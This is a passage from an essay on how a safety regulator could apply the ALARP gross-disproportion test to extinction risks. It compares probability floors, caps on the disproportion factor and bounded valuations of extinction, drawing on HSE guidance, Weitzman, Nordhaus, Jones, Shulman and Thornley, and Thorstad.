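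### How much a floor repairs

With an infinite V, a sharp floor barely changes the ranking of safeguards. A, B and C are all above the floor, so they all have the same infinite benefit. Tossing a coin to decide whether to adopt A has that benefit too, because half of A's reduction is still above one in a million. The regulator can now reject a lottery that gives A a 1 in 20 chance, since it removes only 5 × 10⁻⁷ of risk. With lexical priority, the floor helps more, because cost can decide between safeguards that remove nearly the same amount of risk. But this also leads to the circular ranking that the cheaper versions of A produced.

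The floor is more useful against paralysis. If it applies to Δp, it excludes the hundred thousand safeguards like E that would have used up the world's output. It also limits how many safeguards the regulator could have to buy. Each must reduce the risk by at least one in a million, and together they can't reduce it by more than the baseline, so with a baseline of 5 per cent there can be at most 50,000. But the floor doesn't limit what each may cost. The same baseline allows 25,000 safeguards like C, at a total cost of $12.5 quadrillion, or about 125 years of world output.

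A floor also stops remote side effects from making every precaution impermissible. If the vaccine laboratory's chance of releasing a deadly virus were 10⁻⁷, a rule against adding to extinction risk would no longer forbid the laboratory. Comparing total risks gives the same answer and doesn't require the regulator to ignore anything. The floor has no effect when adopting a safeguard and forgoing it both carry substantial risks.

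A sharp floor on Δp defeats a Pascal's mugger who admits that his claim is very improbable, but not one who knows where the floor is. E's proponents can say that their system removes two in a million instead of one in a trillion, and the regulator then needs evidence to refute them. A claim of two in a million is easier to dispute than one of two in a billion, because it implies that E removes as much risk as C for a five-hundredth of the price. But if the regulator can't disprove the claim and has an infinite disproportion factor, the proponents can also raise the price.

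## Capping the disproportion factor

A regulator could cap the disproportion factor, D, even when the harm is extinction. Unlike a probability floor, which removes small probabilities but doesn't limit D, a cap keeps every probability in the calculation. With a cap of 10, a cost of more than 10 times the expected benefit would be grossly disproportionate, whatever harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

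### Where 10 and 30 come from

British practice comes close to a cap. HSE's rules of thumb end at 10. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 at the highest risk that the regulator would normally accept from a new plant, and a factor of 1 at the level where inspectors stop pressing for improvements. UKOPA's current guide recommends 10 for any pipeline company that hasn't already chosen its own figure. In one of its hypothetical examples, an operator could protect 300 metres of rural pipeline with slabs, which would cost 10.1 times the value of the deaths prevented, or replace the pipe with a thicker one, which would cost 24.9 times that value. UKOPA treats the slabs as borderline and the thicker pipe as grossly disproportionate.

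But 10 isn't always a maximum. HSE tells its inspectors of hazardous installations that the factor should be "at least 10" where a risk is almost intolerable. According to UKOPA, a company in the Republic of Ireland needs a robust justification to use a factor below 10, and may never go below 2.

Some engineers have given higher figures. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a set of slides that an HSE inspector presented to pipeline operators, describes factors above about 30 as rare but gives no source for that figure. Another slide shows a scale of increasing factors that ends with "Going out of business". *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step* (Goose, 2006) proposes a method for calculating the factor, and its simplest version can't produce a figure above 30. Goose also worked for HSE but was giving a personal view.

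These figures show that regulators can work for decades with factors of around 10. But they come from industries where even a very bad accident would kill only a few thousand people, so they are weak evidence about what the factor should be for extinction.

### What the factor is for

A cap is easier to defend if the reasons for having a disproportion factor don't keep getting stronger as the harm gets worse.

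The disproportion factor is partly a deliberate bias towards safety. The company that would pay for a safeguard usually also judges whether it is worth having, and other people often bear the risk if the company gets this wrong. Goose notes that, because of this bias, disproportion must be gross even when the risk is low. The case for the bias is as strong for a faulty ladder as for an exploding refinery, so it doesn't support a larger factor for extinction.

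The factor also allows for uncertainty. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that a cost twice the benefit may not differ significantly from one equal to it. Suppose an engineer's middle estimate of Δp is one in a million, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher, the same, or ten times lower. The average is 3.7 in a million, so the middle estimate understates the expected benefit by a factor of about 4, which the disproportion factor can correct. If the possible error were a factor of 100 in either direction, the correction would be about 34.

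We usually know much less about extinction than about industrial accidents, so this reason tends to be stronger for extinction. But an engineer who puts the average into the formula has already made the correction. HSE also expects companies to use "cautious best estimates", which allow for some of the uncertainty before anyone applies the factor. Errors can also be more likely in one direction. E's proponents have an interest in exaggerating, so their figure is much more likely to be too high than too low, which makes uncertainty a reason to spend less.

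Finally, many people think that one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. HSE gives more weight to hazards that could kill many people at once, such as an explosion in a built-up area. This reason clearly gets stronger with severity, and extinction is the extreme case, but it is a judgement about how bad an outcome is, which V is supposed to measure. HSE's staff have adjusted valuations for other reasons of this kind. Both Rushton and UKOPA's 2004 draft count a death from cancer as twice as bad as other deaths by doubling its monetary value, without changing the factor.

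### Counting the same harm twice

The main argument for a cap is that a factor that rises with severity counts severity twice, because V already rises with severity. Goose warns engineers not to introduce the bias towards safety more than once, particularly when they put a value on human harm.

Adding a safeguard's financial savings to its benefits is an easy mistake to make, because the factor multiplies everything on the benefit side. UKOPA's draft gives the example of repairs. Suppose a £100,000 safeguard would prevent an expected £5,000 of injuries and £20,000 of damage to the plant. HSE would subtract the £20,000 from the cost, leaving £80,000 to set against £5,000. The ratio is 16, so the safeguard fails at a factor of 10. If a company added the £20,000 to the benefits instead, the ratio would be 4 and the safeguard would pass.

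The effect is far larger for extinction. In an earlier example, D was 10 for an accident that killed a thousand people and rose in proportion to the death toll. V does too, so D × V rises with the square of the toll. Compare a one-in-a-million chance of extinction with eight accidents, each certain to kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases, which we value at $80 billion. The regulator would require spending of up to $800 billion to prevent the eight accidents, but up to $6.4 quintillion, or about 64,000 years of world output, to remove the extinction risk. With D capped at 10, the limit is $800 billion in both cases.

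Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which is a good reason to raise V. Many people will think it is also a reason to give the two cases different limits, but a regulator who includes future generations in V and then raises D on their account counts them twice.

Goose's method counts harm twice on purpose, since the factor rises with both the average number of deaths in an accident and the expected number of deaths per year. This can be reasonable if a regulator wants to give large accidents extra weight and has thought about how much. But in the example of the eight accidents, the regulator gives extinction eight million times as much weight per expected death, and it is hard to believe anyone would choose that figure deliberately.

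### The four safeguards under a cap

With V at $80 quadrillion, a cap limits how much spending the regulator can require for a given benefit. C, which costs 3.1 times its benefit, passes with a cap of 10 but not with a cap of 1 or 3, and E fails under all three. Even with a cap of 10, the regulator would stop requiring C if its cost rose above $1.6 trillion.

The cap's main defect is that it limits D but not V, and only their product matters. If V is a thousand times larger, a cap of 10 has the same effect as a factor of 10,000 with the old V. The table shows which safeguards the regulator must require.

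| Cap on D | V = $80 quadrillion | V a thousand times larger | V infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, E |
| 3 | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, E |
| 10 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C, E |
| 30 | A, B, C | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, E |

If V is a thousand times larger, E's ratio falls from 12,500 to 12.5, so E only just fails at 10. E would pass if V were 1,250 times larger, which is what the regulator would get by counting 10 trillion lives instead of 8 billion, at $10 million each. Someone who cares about future generations might think 10 trillion is too low.

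If V is infinite, the cap has no effect. Feakins and colleagues describe a risk owner who faces an apparently infinite harm. A law capping D at 10, or even at 1, would bring that owner no closer to being allowed to deploy an AI system. A cap also doesn't affect a regulator who gives extinction lexical priority, since that rule doesn't use D.

A Pascal's mugger can get around a cap on D by claiming that more lives are at stake. E's proponents can do this without changing the probability of one in a trillion. They don't have to invent the extra lives, because they can count everyone who might live in the next million years. To prevent this, the regulator needs a separate limit on V, such as a maximum value for any outcome.

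### Is the number arbitrary?

Critics can fairly say that nobody has shown why the maximum should be 10 rather than 5 or 50. Goose does not claim "any underlying scientific truth", and scaled down the preferred version of the method to produce fewer factors above 10, in line with existing guidance. The method's results are therefore not independent evidence for a maximum of 10.

We could try to derive a disproportion factor from the reasons for having one. We could use 2 for the bias towards safety, which is the lowest factor the Irish rules allow, and 3.7 for estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Multiplying them gives about 7, which is close to 10, though this may be a coincidence. If engineers already use average estimates, only the 2 is left. If C's Δp needed the same 3.7 correction, its ratio would fall from 3.1 to about 0.8, so C would still pass.

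The exact value of a cap matters less than the exact value of a floor. A floor can make the maximum spending jump from nothing to $800 billion, whereas raising a cap from 10 to 30 only triples the maximum for each safeguard. In the example, any cap from 4 to 12,000 gives the same four decisions. The choice of cap matters more if there are many safeguards like C, some costing 5 times their benefit and others 20 times.

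Parliament could also pick a maximum ratio itself. In March, UK ministers promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and hoped to finish before the end of the year. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the wider programme's key clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days overdue. The Taskforce had proposed that the law should list what makes a measure proportionate, including the likelihood of the hazard, the number of people it could harm and the cost, but it didn't propose a maximum ratio. Even a statutory maximum would leave open what value to put on the harm.

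### Extinction and two tanks of chlorine

If D reaches its maximum at a large industrial accident, it can't be higher for extinction. In Goose's method, for example, an engineer scores a hazard from 1 to 3 on how many people an average accident would kill, how many deaths to expect each year, and how much worse the worst accident is than the average one. The factor is the product of the three scores, plus 3. A pair of 80-tonne chlorine tanks, whose worst accident would kill about 4,500 people, gets a factor of 21. A hazard that could only cause extinction would get a factor of 12. It would score 3 on the first two measures but 1 on the third, because its worst accident is the same as its average one.

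D only determines how far spending may exceed the value of the harm, so a higher factor for the chlorine tanks than for the survival of humanity is less absurd than it seems. Extinction has a V eight million times that of an accident that kills a thousand people, so with the same D, the regulator would spend eight million times as much for the same reduction in probability. Defenders of a cap can argue that V should reflect the severity of the harm and D only the caution. This also makes the regulator's reasoning easier to check. Critics can ask how many future people a very large V includes and what each life is worth, whereas a factor of 12,500 "for severity" could include almost anything.

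In practice, officials may find it easier to change D. The British value for preventing a death comes from the appraisal of road schemes, and UKOPA puts it at about £2.5 million in 2025 prices. Companies may use a higher figure, but the law gives officials much more discretion over what counts as gross disproportion. An official who thinks the standard value is too low for extinction might therefore raise D instead. The formula gives the same answer as it would if the official raised V, as long as nobody else raises V for the same reason.

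### A factor that levels off

The regulator could also let D rise with severity towards a ceiling. For example, if N is the number of deaths, it could use

**D = 1 + 29 × N ÷ (N + 1,000)**

D is then 1.6 for an accident that kills 20 people, 15.5 for a thousand deaths and 29.7 for 100,000. For extinction it is almost exactly 30, so the factor is nearly the same for the loss of a town as for the loss of humanity. Replacing the 1,000 in the formula with a billion would give the two very different factors, but D would be practically 1 for every industrial accident, far below what HSE uses for serious ones.

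A logarithmic factor, which rises by a similar amount each time the toll is multiplied by ten, avoids this problem. Goose's preferred version works roughly like this and has no ceiling, partly because the worst accident at a toxic site can be thousands of times worse than the average one. For a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of extinction, it gives a factor of about 111, and E would still cost more than a hundred times too much. If the toll were 10 trillion lives, the factor would rise only to about 185, but E would pass easily because V would be 1,250 times larger. A factor that rises this slowly hardly needs a ceiling, and a ceiling wouldn't stop E from passing at the larger toll.

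A regulator who still wanted a cap would have to base it on how much people dislike losing many lives at once, because the bias towards safety doesn't grow with severity and allowances for uncertainty belong in Δp. Researchers could ask people how many separate deaths they would accept to prevent a single disaster that killed a thousand people, then a million, and see whether the extra weight given to each death in the disaster levelled off. For extinction, the answers would probably also reflect the loss of future generations, and a regulator who had already included those in V would have to separate the two.

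## Limiting the value placed on extinction

A cap on the disproportion factor achieves little if V can grow without limit, because the formula uses only their product. The regulator could instead adopt a bounded valuation, in which no outcome, including extinction, counts for more than some finite amount. It could do this by counting only people now alive, estimating what people would pay from their actual incomes, measuring outcomes on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, or allowing for the chance that humanity would have died out soon anyway. These methods give very different values for V, and each rests on an assumption that some people reject.

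### Counting only people now alive

The $80 quadrillion in our example comes from the simplest method, which multiplies the present population by the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley apply a version of it to the United States. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, such as prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and research on controlling AI. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume the measures would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

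With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five-ninths of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans, that means 181,500 lives saved on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted by 7 per cent a year. The benefit is still worth at least $646 billion, and about $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive today.

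The least certain figure is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate more vivid but gives no independent reason to believe it. The conclusion has some room for error, though, because the measures would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the 1.85 per cent risk of global catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. With assumptions they find more realistic (0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

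The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley think foreigners' lives are a further reason to act, and that other countries could share the cost. A $1 trillion measure that removed 0.1 points of risk would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but a group of countries could reasonably pay for it together.

### What people would pay from limited incomes

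V is $80 quadrillion, or about 800 years of world output, so humanity could never pay it. Another approach is to ask how much people would spend on survival if every dollar came out of their own consumption.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, does this for the United States. In his model, people face a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of a decade. Until then, they divide their income each year between consumption and reducing that risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual output per person. But, as in Martin and Pindyck's model, giving up another dollar hurts more as people become poorer.

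In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent and money could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk doubles to 2 per cent, the best share rises only to 23.2 per cent, because people have less left to give up.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. These results exclude the value of future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, although Jones doesn't think this was necessarily the right amount.

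In a third of the simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing. This happens when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, by Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth. It would buy 60 cents' worth if spending were a fifth as effective or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, and 30 cents' worth if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The model therefore gives a regulator grounds for refusing safeguard E, which offers less than a hundredth of a cent in benefit per dollar even if its proponents' claims are true.

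Jones's claim that spending at least 1 per cent is justified in most cases refers to most of the combinations he tried. He let the risk vary evenly between 0 and 2 per cent, and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 per cent. Nobody has data on that share. Someone who thinks money can hardly reduce the risk should give more weight to the simulations in which the justified spending was zero.

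Limited incomes cap spending but don't by themselves make V finite. If the people in Jones's model valued survival infinitely, they would spend almost everything they had. V is finite because real people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. They drive cars and take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and economists infer the $10 million from such choices.

### How an expected loss can become infinite

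The expected loss may be infinite even if no one assigns an infinite value to any particular disaster. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, the "dismal theorem", and applied it to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

The theorem depends on fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they get more extreme. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two curves for how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. On the thin-tailed bell curve, the chance of at least 10°C is 7 in 10 million. On the fat-tailed curve it is 1.4 per cent, about 20,000 times higher. Observations of ordinary climates contain too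 little information about extremes to show which curve is right.

Suppose future living standards follow a bell curve. If economists knew its spread, the expected loss would be finite. But they must estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread could always be larger than it looks. Averaging over all possible spreads produces a fat tail. Weitzman also assumes that the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people come closer to having nothing. Far enough out in the tail, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, and no finite amount of data changes this.

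Even if a regulator doesn't call extinction infinitely bad, V could still be infinite, because finite stakes can have an infinite expected value, as in the St Petersburg lottery.

One of the economist William Nordhaus's two main replies is that the theorem depends on an implausible attitude to ruin. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions about welfare, if a collision would leave us with nothing, we should pay to prevent it even if its probability were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus proposes treating that outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as economists put a finite value on preventing one person's death.

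His other reply is that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. They were common, especially in poor countries, but the worst weren't frequent enough to make the expected loss infinite unless people were more averse to risk than economists usually find. This is reasonable evidence about wars and depressions but much weaker evidence about extinction, because no country in the data lost its whole population.

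Nordhaus also points out that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include policies. If nothing can be done about the worst asteroids, they make no difference to what we should spend, however much they add to the expected loss. The ALARP formula already accounts for this, because it uses the reduction in risk, Δp, rather than the total risk.

### A scale with a top and a bottom

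Weitzman had already accepted that the loss needs a limit, and Weitzman sets one by assuming that people die if their consumption falls below a certain level. The level depends on the value of a statistical life, which he writes as λ and measures in multiples of present consumption. If C is consumption as a multiple of today's, and people are as averse to risk as he thinks plausible, the welfare of someone alive is

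**U = 1 + λ − 1 ÷ C**

Death scores zero, and no amount of wealth can score more than 1 + λ. This is a bounded utility function, so the expected loss can't be infinite whatever the probabilities are. We can use it to work out what share of their consumption people would give up to remove a probability p of death:

**share = λp ÷ (1 + λp)**

If λ is 100, roughly what Weitzman takes from studies of individual risks, the results are as follows.

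| Probability of death removed | Value at a constant price, as a share of consumption | Share people would actually pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000% | 91% |
| Certain death | 10,000% | 99% |

Our regulator can use the constant price for each of the four safeguards, since even the most effective reduces the risk of death by only 5 in 100,000. But if people were almost certain to die, the constant price would badly overstate the value of a programme that removed a tenth of that risk.

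Weitzman doesn't think that imposing a limit solves the problem, because the answer then depends on the limit. He would like λ to represent the value of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, and thinks that 100 may be much too low. With λ at 1,000, people would give up 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. With λ at 100, they would give up 33 per cent. Both figures are finite, but nobody knows how to choose between them.

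The scale's upper limit also matters because, as Tarsney points out, a bounded scale can still give enormous weight to small changes in the probability of extinction. With λ at 100, for example, today's living standard scores 100 out of a possible 101. Doubling everyone's consumption would add only half a point, the same as removing a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction. Even unlimited wealth for everyone wouldn't justify accepting an additional 1 per cent risk.

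A regulator who wants to count future generations could put a similar limit on the number of lives lost. Suppose that V starts at $10 million per life but can never exceed $800 quadrillion:

**V = $800 quadrillion × N ÷ (N + 80 billion)**

Here N is the number of lives lost, including those of people who would never be born. The 8 billion people now alive are worth about $73 quadrillion on this scale, and 10 trillion lives are worth $794 quadrillion. Raising the number to 10¹⁶ adds less than 1 per cent. Counting more future people therefore adds almost nothing to the case for E, whose benefit can't exceed $800,000.

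### Letting continuing risk shorten the future

The remaining method appeals to the risk of extinction in later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, its expected future is short, so preventing extinction now gains much less than people suppose. This argument requires neither a limit on value nor indifference to future people.

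His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that each carries the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

**v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r**

Surviving the present century gains v for the century itself and then a future worth v × (1 − r) ÷ r. Together these come to v ÷ r. Now suppose that a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

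**f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v**

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk each gain half a century's worth of value. *Summary* (Harris, 2023) explains that halving a high risk prevents extinction more often but saves a shorter future. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century.

In our formula, V becomes v ÷ r. If a century of human life is worth $80 quadrillion and the risk is 20 per cent a century, V is $400 quadrillion. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, V is 200 times larger. So people who think humanity is in great danger should value each unit of risk removed less, as long as they expect the danger to continue.

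Thorstad shows that the result doesn't depend on every century being equally valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5v, which is larger still but not vast.

The crucial assumption is that the danger continues. Many people who worry about extinction believe that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to almost nothing if we get through it. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long life ahead if they survive, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. Extra protection this weekend is extremely valuable to the first person, but the second will almost certainly die within the year anyway. If the risk after the peril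 is 0.01 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 160v if the peril lasts two centuries, but only 0.1v if it lasts 50.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People may become wiser or richer and spend more on safety, but he sees no good reason to expect either change to make the risk thousands of times smaller. His argument leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could make humanity permanently safe, which he mentions only in a footnote. Commenters on Harris's summary objected that this possibility is the main reason many people believe in a time of perils. One also found it hard to imagine a danger that would stay at 10 per cent a century forever, since an advanced civilisation could build defences against everything it knew about.

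*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes what seems to be the most serious objection. To keep the expected future small, one must think permanent safety extremely unlikely, not just unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that after this century the risk drops to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes V about 10,000v, or $800 quintillion, and the regulator would have to buy E at a factor of 10. If we treated every constant level of future risk between 0 and 20 per cent as equally likely, the average of v ÷ r would be infinite, which is Weitzman's problem again. Thorstad's argument shows that V need not be astronomical, but it bounds V only if the regulator is willing to rule out very safe futures.

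The same reasoning makes very large estimates of the future population harder to accept. With 8 billion people a century, 10¹⁶ future lives would take 1.25 million centuries, so the risk would have to average less than about one in a million per century. According to a *Summary* of a related Thorstad paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent or more. They can expect so many future lives only if they also expect the risk to fall by a factor of over 100,000.

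### How much harder a bound makes mugging

The table compares the methods by how much risk a $1 billion measure must remove to be worth its cost, with D set to 1 and each life valued at $10 million. It also shows which of the four safeguards the regulator must require.

| What V includes | V | Break-even probability for $1 billion, D = 1 | Required at D = 1 | Required at D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
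| 330 million Americans | $3.3 quadrillion | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | A, B | A, B |
| 8 billion people now alive | $80 quadrillion | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ | A, B | A, B, C |
| Future centuries, each with a 20% risk | $400 quadrillion | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Any number of lives, up to a fixed limit | $800 quadrillion | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | $10²³ | 10⁻¹⁴ | A, B, C, E | A, B, C, E |

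The break-even probability for Americans alone is 30 million times the one for 10¹⁶ future lives. Plausible disagreements about D change this probability far less. A and B pass in every row, so a regulator can adopt them without deciding how much future people matter.

If V includes 10¹⁶ lives, E's proponents don't need to exaggerate, because the probability they claim, 10⁻¹², is already 100 times what they need. If V covers only people now alive, they must raise that probability 12,500 times, to 1 in 80 million. If it covers only Americans, they must claim 1 in 3.3 million. Higher probabilities are easier to dispute, but a finite V doesn't help the regulator judge whether they are true. A mugger facing a bound can't get more money by naming more victims, but he can still name a higher probability, so the regulator still needs evidence or a sceptical adjustment of the kind Karnofsky proposed.

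Bounding V also leaves a credulous regulator open to exploitation by many muggers. With a baseline risk of 5 per cent, V at $80 quadrillion and D at 1, they could together extract about 40 years of world output, unless V fell as the payments made people poorer.

### What a low bound leaves out

If only people now alive count, extinction in 2200 would not count as a loss, since everyone who counts will already be dead. Few people would accept that. A regulator could avoid this conclusion by counting whoever is alive when the disaster strikes, but extinction would still be no worse than the deaths it causes.

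The problem is clearest for refuges, shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Suppose a refuge for 10,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of being needed, and everyone outside it would die. At $10 million a life, it is worth $1 billion for the people it saves. If the survivors would eventually have 10¹⁶ descendants, valuing those lives at the same rate makes the refuge worth a trillion times as much. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods" because they do little for the present generation but could greatly improve humanity's prospects.

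Values for small individual risks may also be the wrong starting point, even for the people now alive. Someone who accepts a little more danger for higher pay expects their children, friends and country to survive if they die, but extinction would destroy all of these too. Shulman and Thornley add that a death from nuclear winter or an engineered plague may be worse than a death on the road. Both points suggest that $10 million is too low. Of our four safeguards, though, a moderate correction matters only for C, which could then pass even at a factor of 1.

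A valuation that levels off gradually has a different defect, which is that each additional death counts for less than the one before. Suppose the regulator uses the curve above but sets the limit at $80 quadrillion, so that the present population is valued at half the limit. The first deaths in a disaster count for $10 million each, but after 8 billion people have died, one more death counts for only $2.5 million. A war that killed half of humanity would cost $27 quadrillion, and killing the other half as well would add only $13 quadrillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit held almost the opposite view. As *High risk, low reward* recounts, he thought the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the last deaths also end the human future.

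Weitzman found the same defect in a common formula for climate damage. He calculated that the formula puts the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19 per cent of world output, which is like the economy growing by 1.9 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent for two centuries. The formula's author designed it for much smaller temperature rises, but anyone who used it for extreme ones would conclude that they hardly mattered. Raising the limit on V reduces this problem. With a limit of $800 quadrillion, the last of the 8 billion deaths still counts for about $8.3 million. But with any limit that restrains the mugger, V must level off somewhere, and further losses beyond that point count for almost nothing.

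### Voters and future generations

The case for basing V on present people's interests is partly democratic. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would pay for a measure, so the measures it supports seldom cost them much more than that. A policy based on the enormous value of future generations would cost them far more, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it would soon lose public support. They also think that people who care most about the long-term future have a moral reason to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

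The proposal still gives future people some weight, because many citizens would pay something to help humanity survive even if they gained nothing themselves, and governments can count this altruistic willingness to pay. The US Department of Justice did something similar when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make public buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists who want more spending should try to persuade the public, and V will rise if people change their minds.

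Longtermists can reply that future people can't vote or pay, so under this proposal their survival counts only as much as the present generation cares about it. We wouldn't normally let one group's generosity determine what another group's lives are worth. The public's views on extinction may also be too unstable to settle the matter. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure was 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and 77 per cent when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

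These are good objections to a low V as a measure of how bad extinction would be, but they are weaker objections to using a low V to decide what a regulator may make people pay. A longtermist can believe that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives and still accept that an official has no authority to impose the spending this would justify. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists openly commit to such a compromise, since they expect it to reduce risk nearly as much as a far more expensive policy would. It would achieve much less if the only effective safeguards cost more than present people would ever agree to pay.
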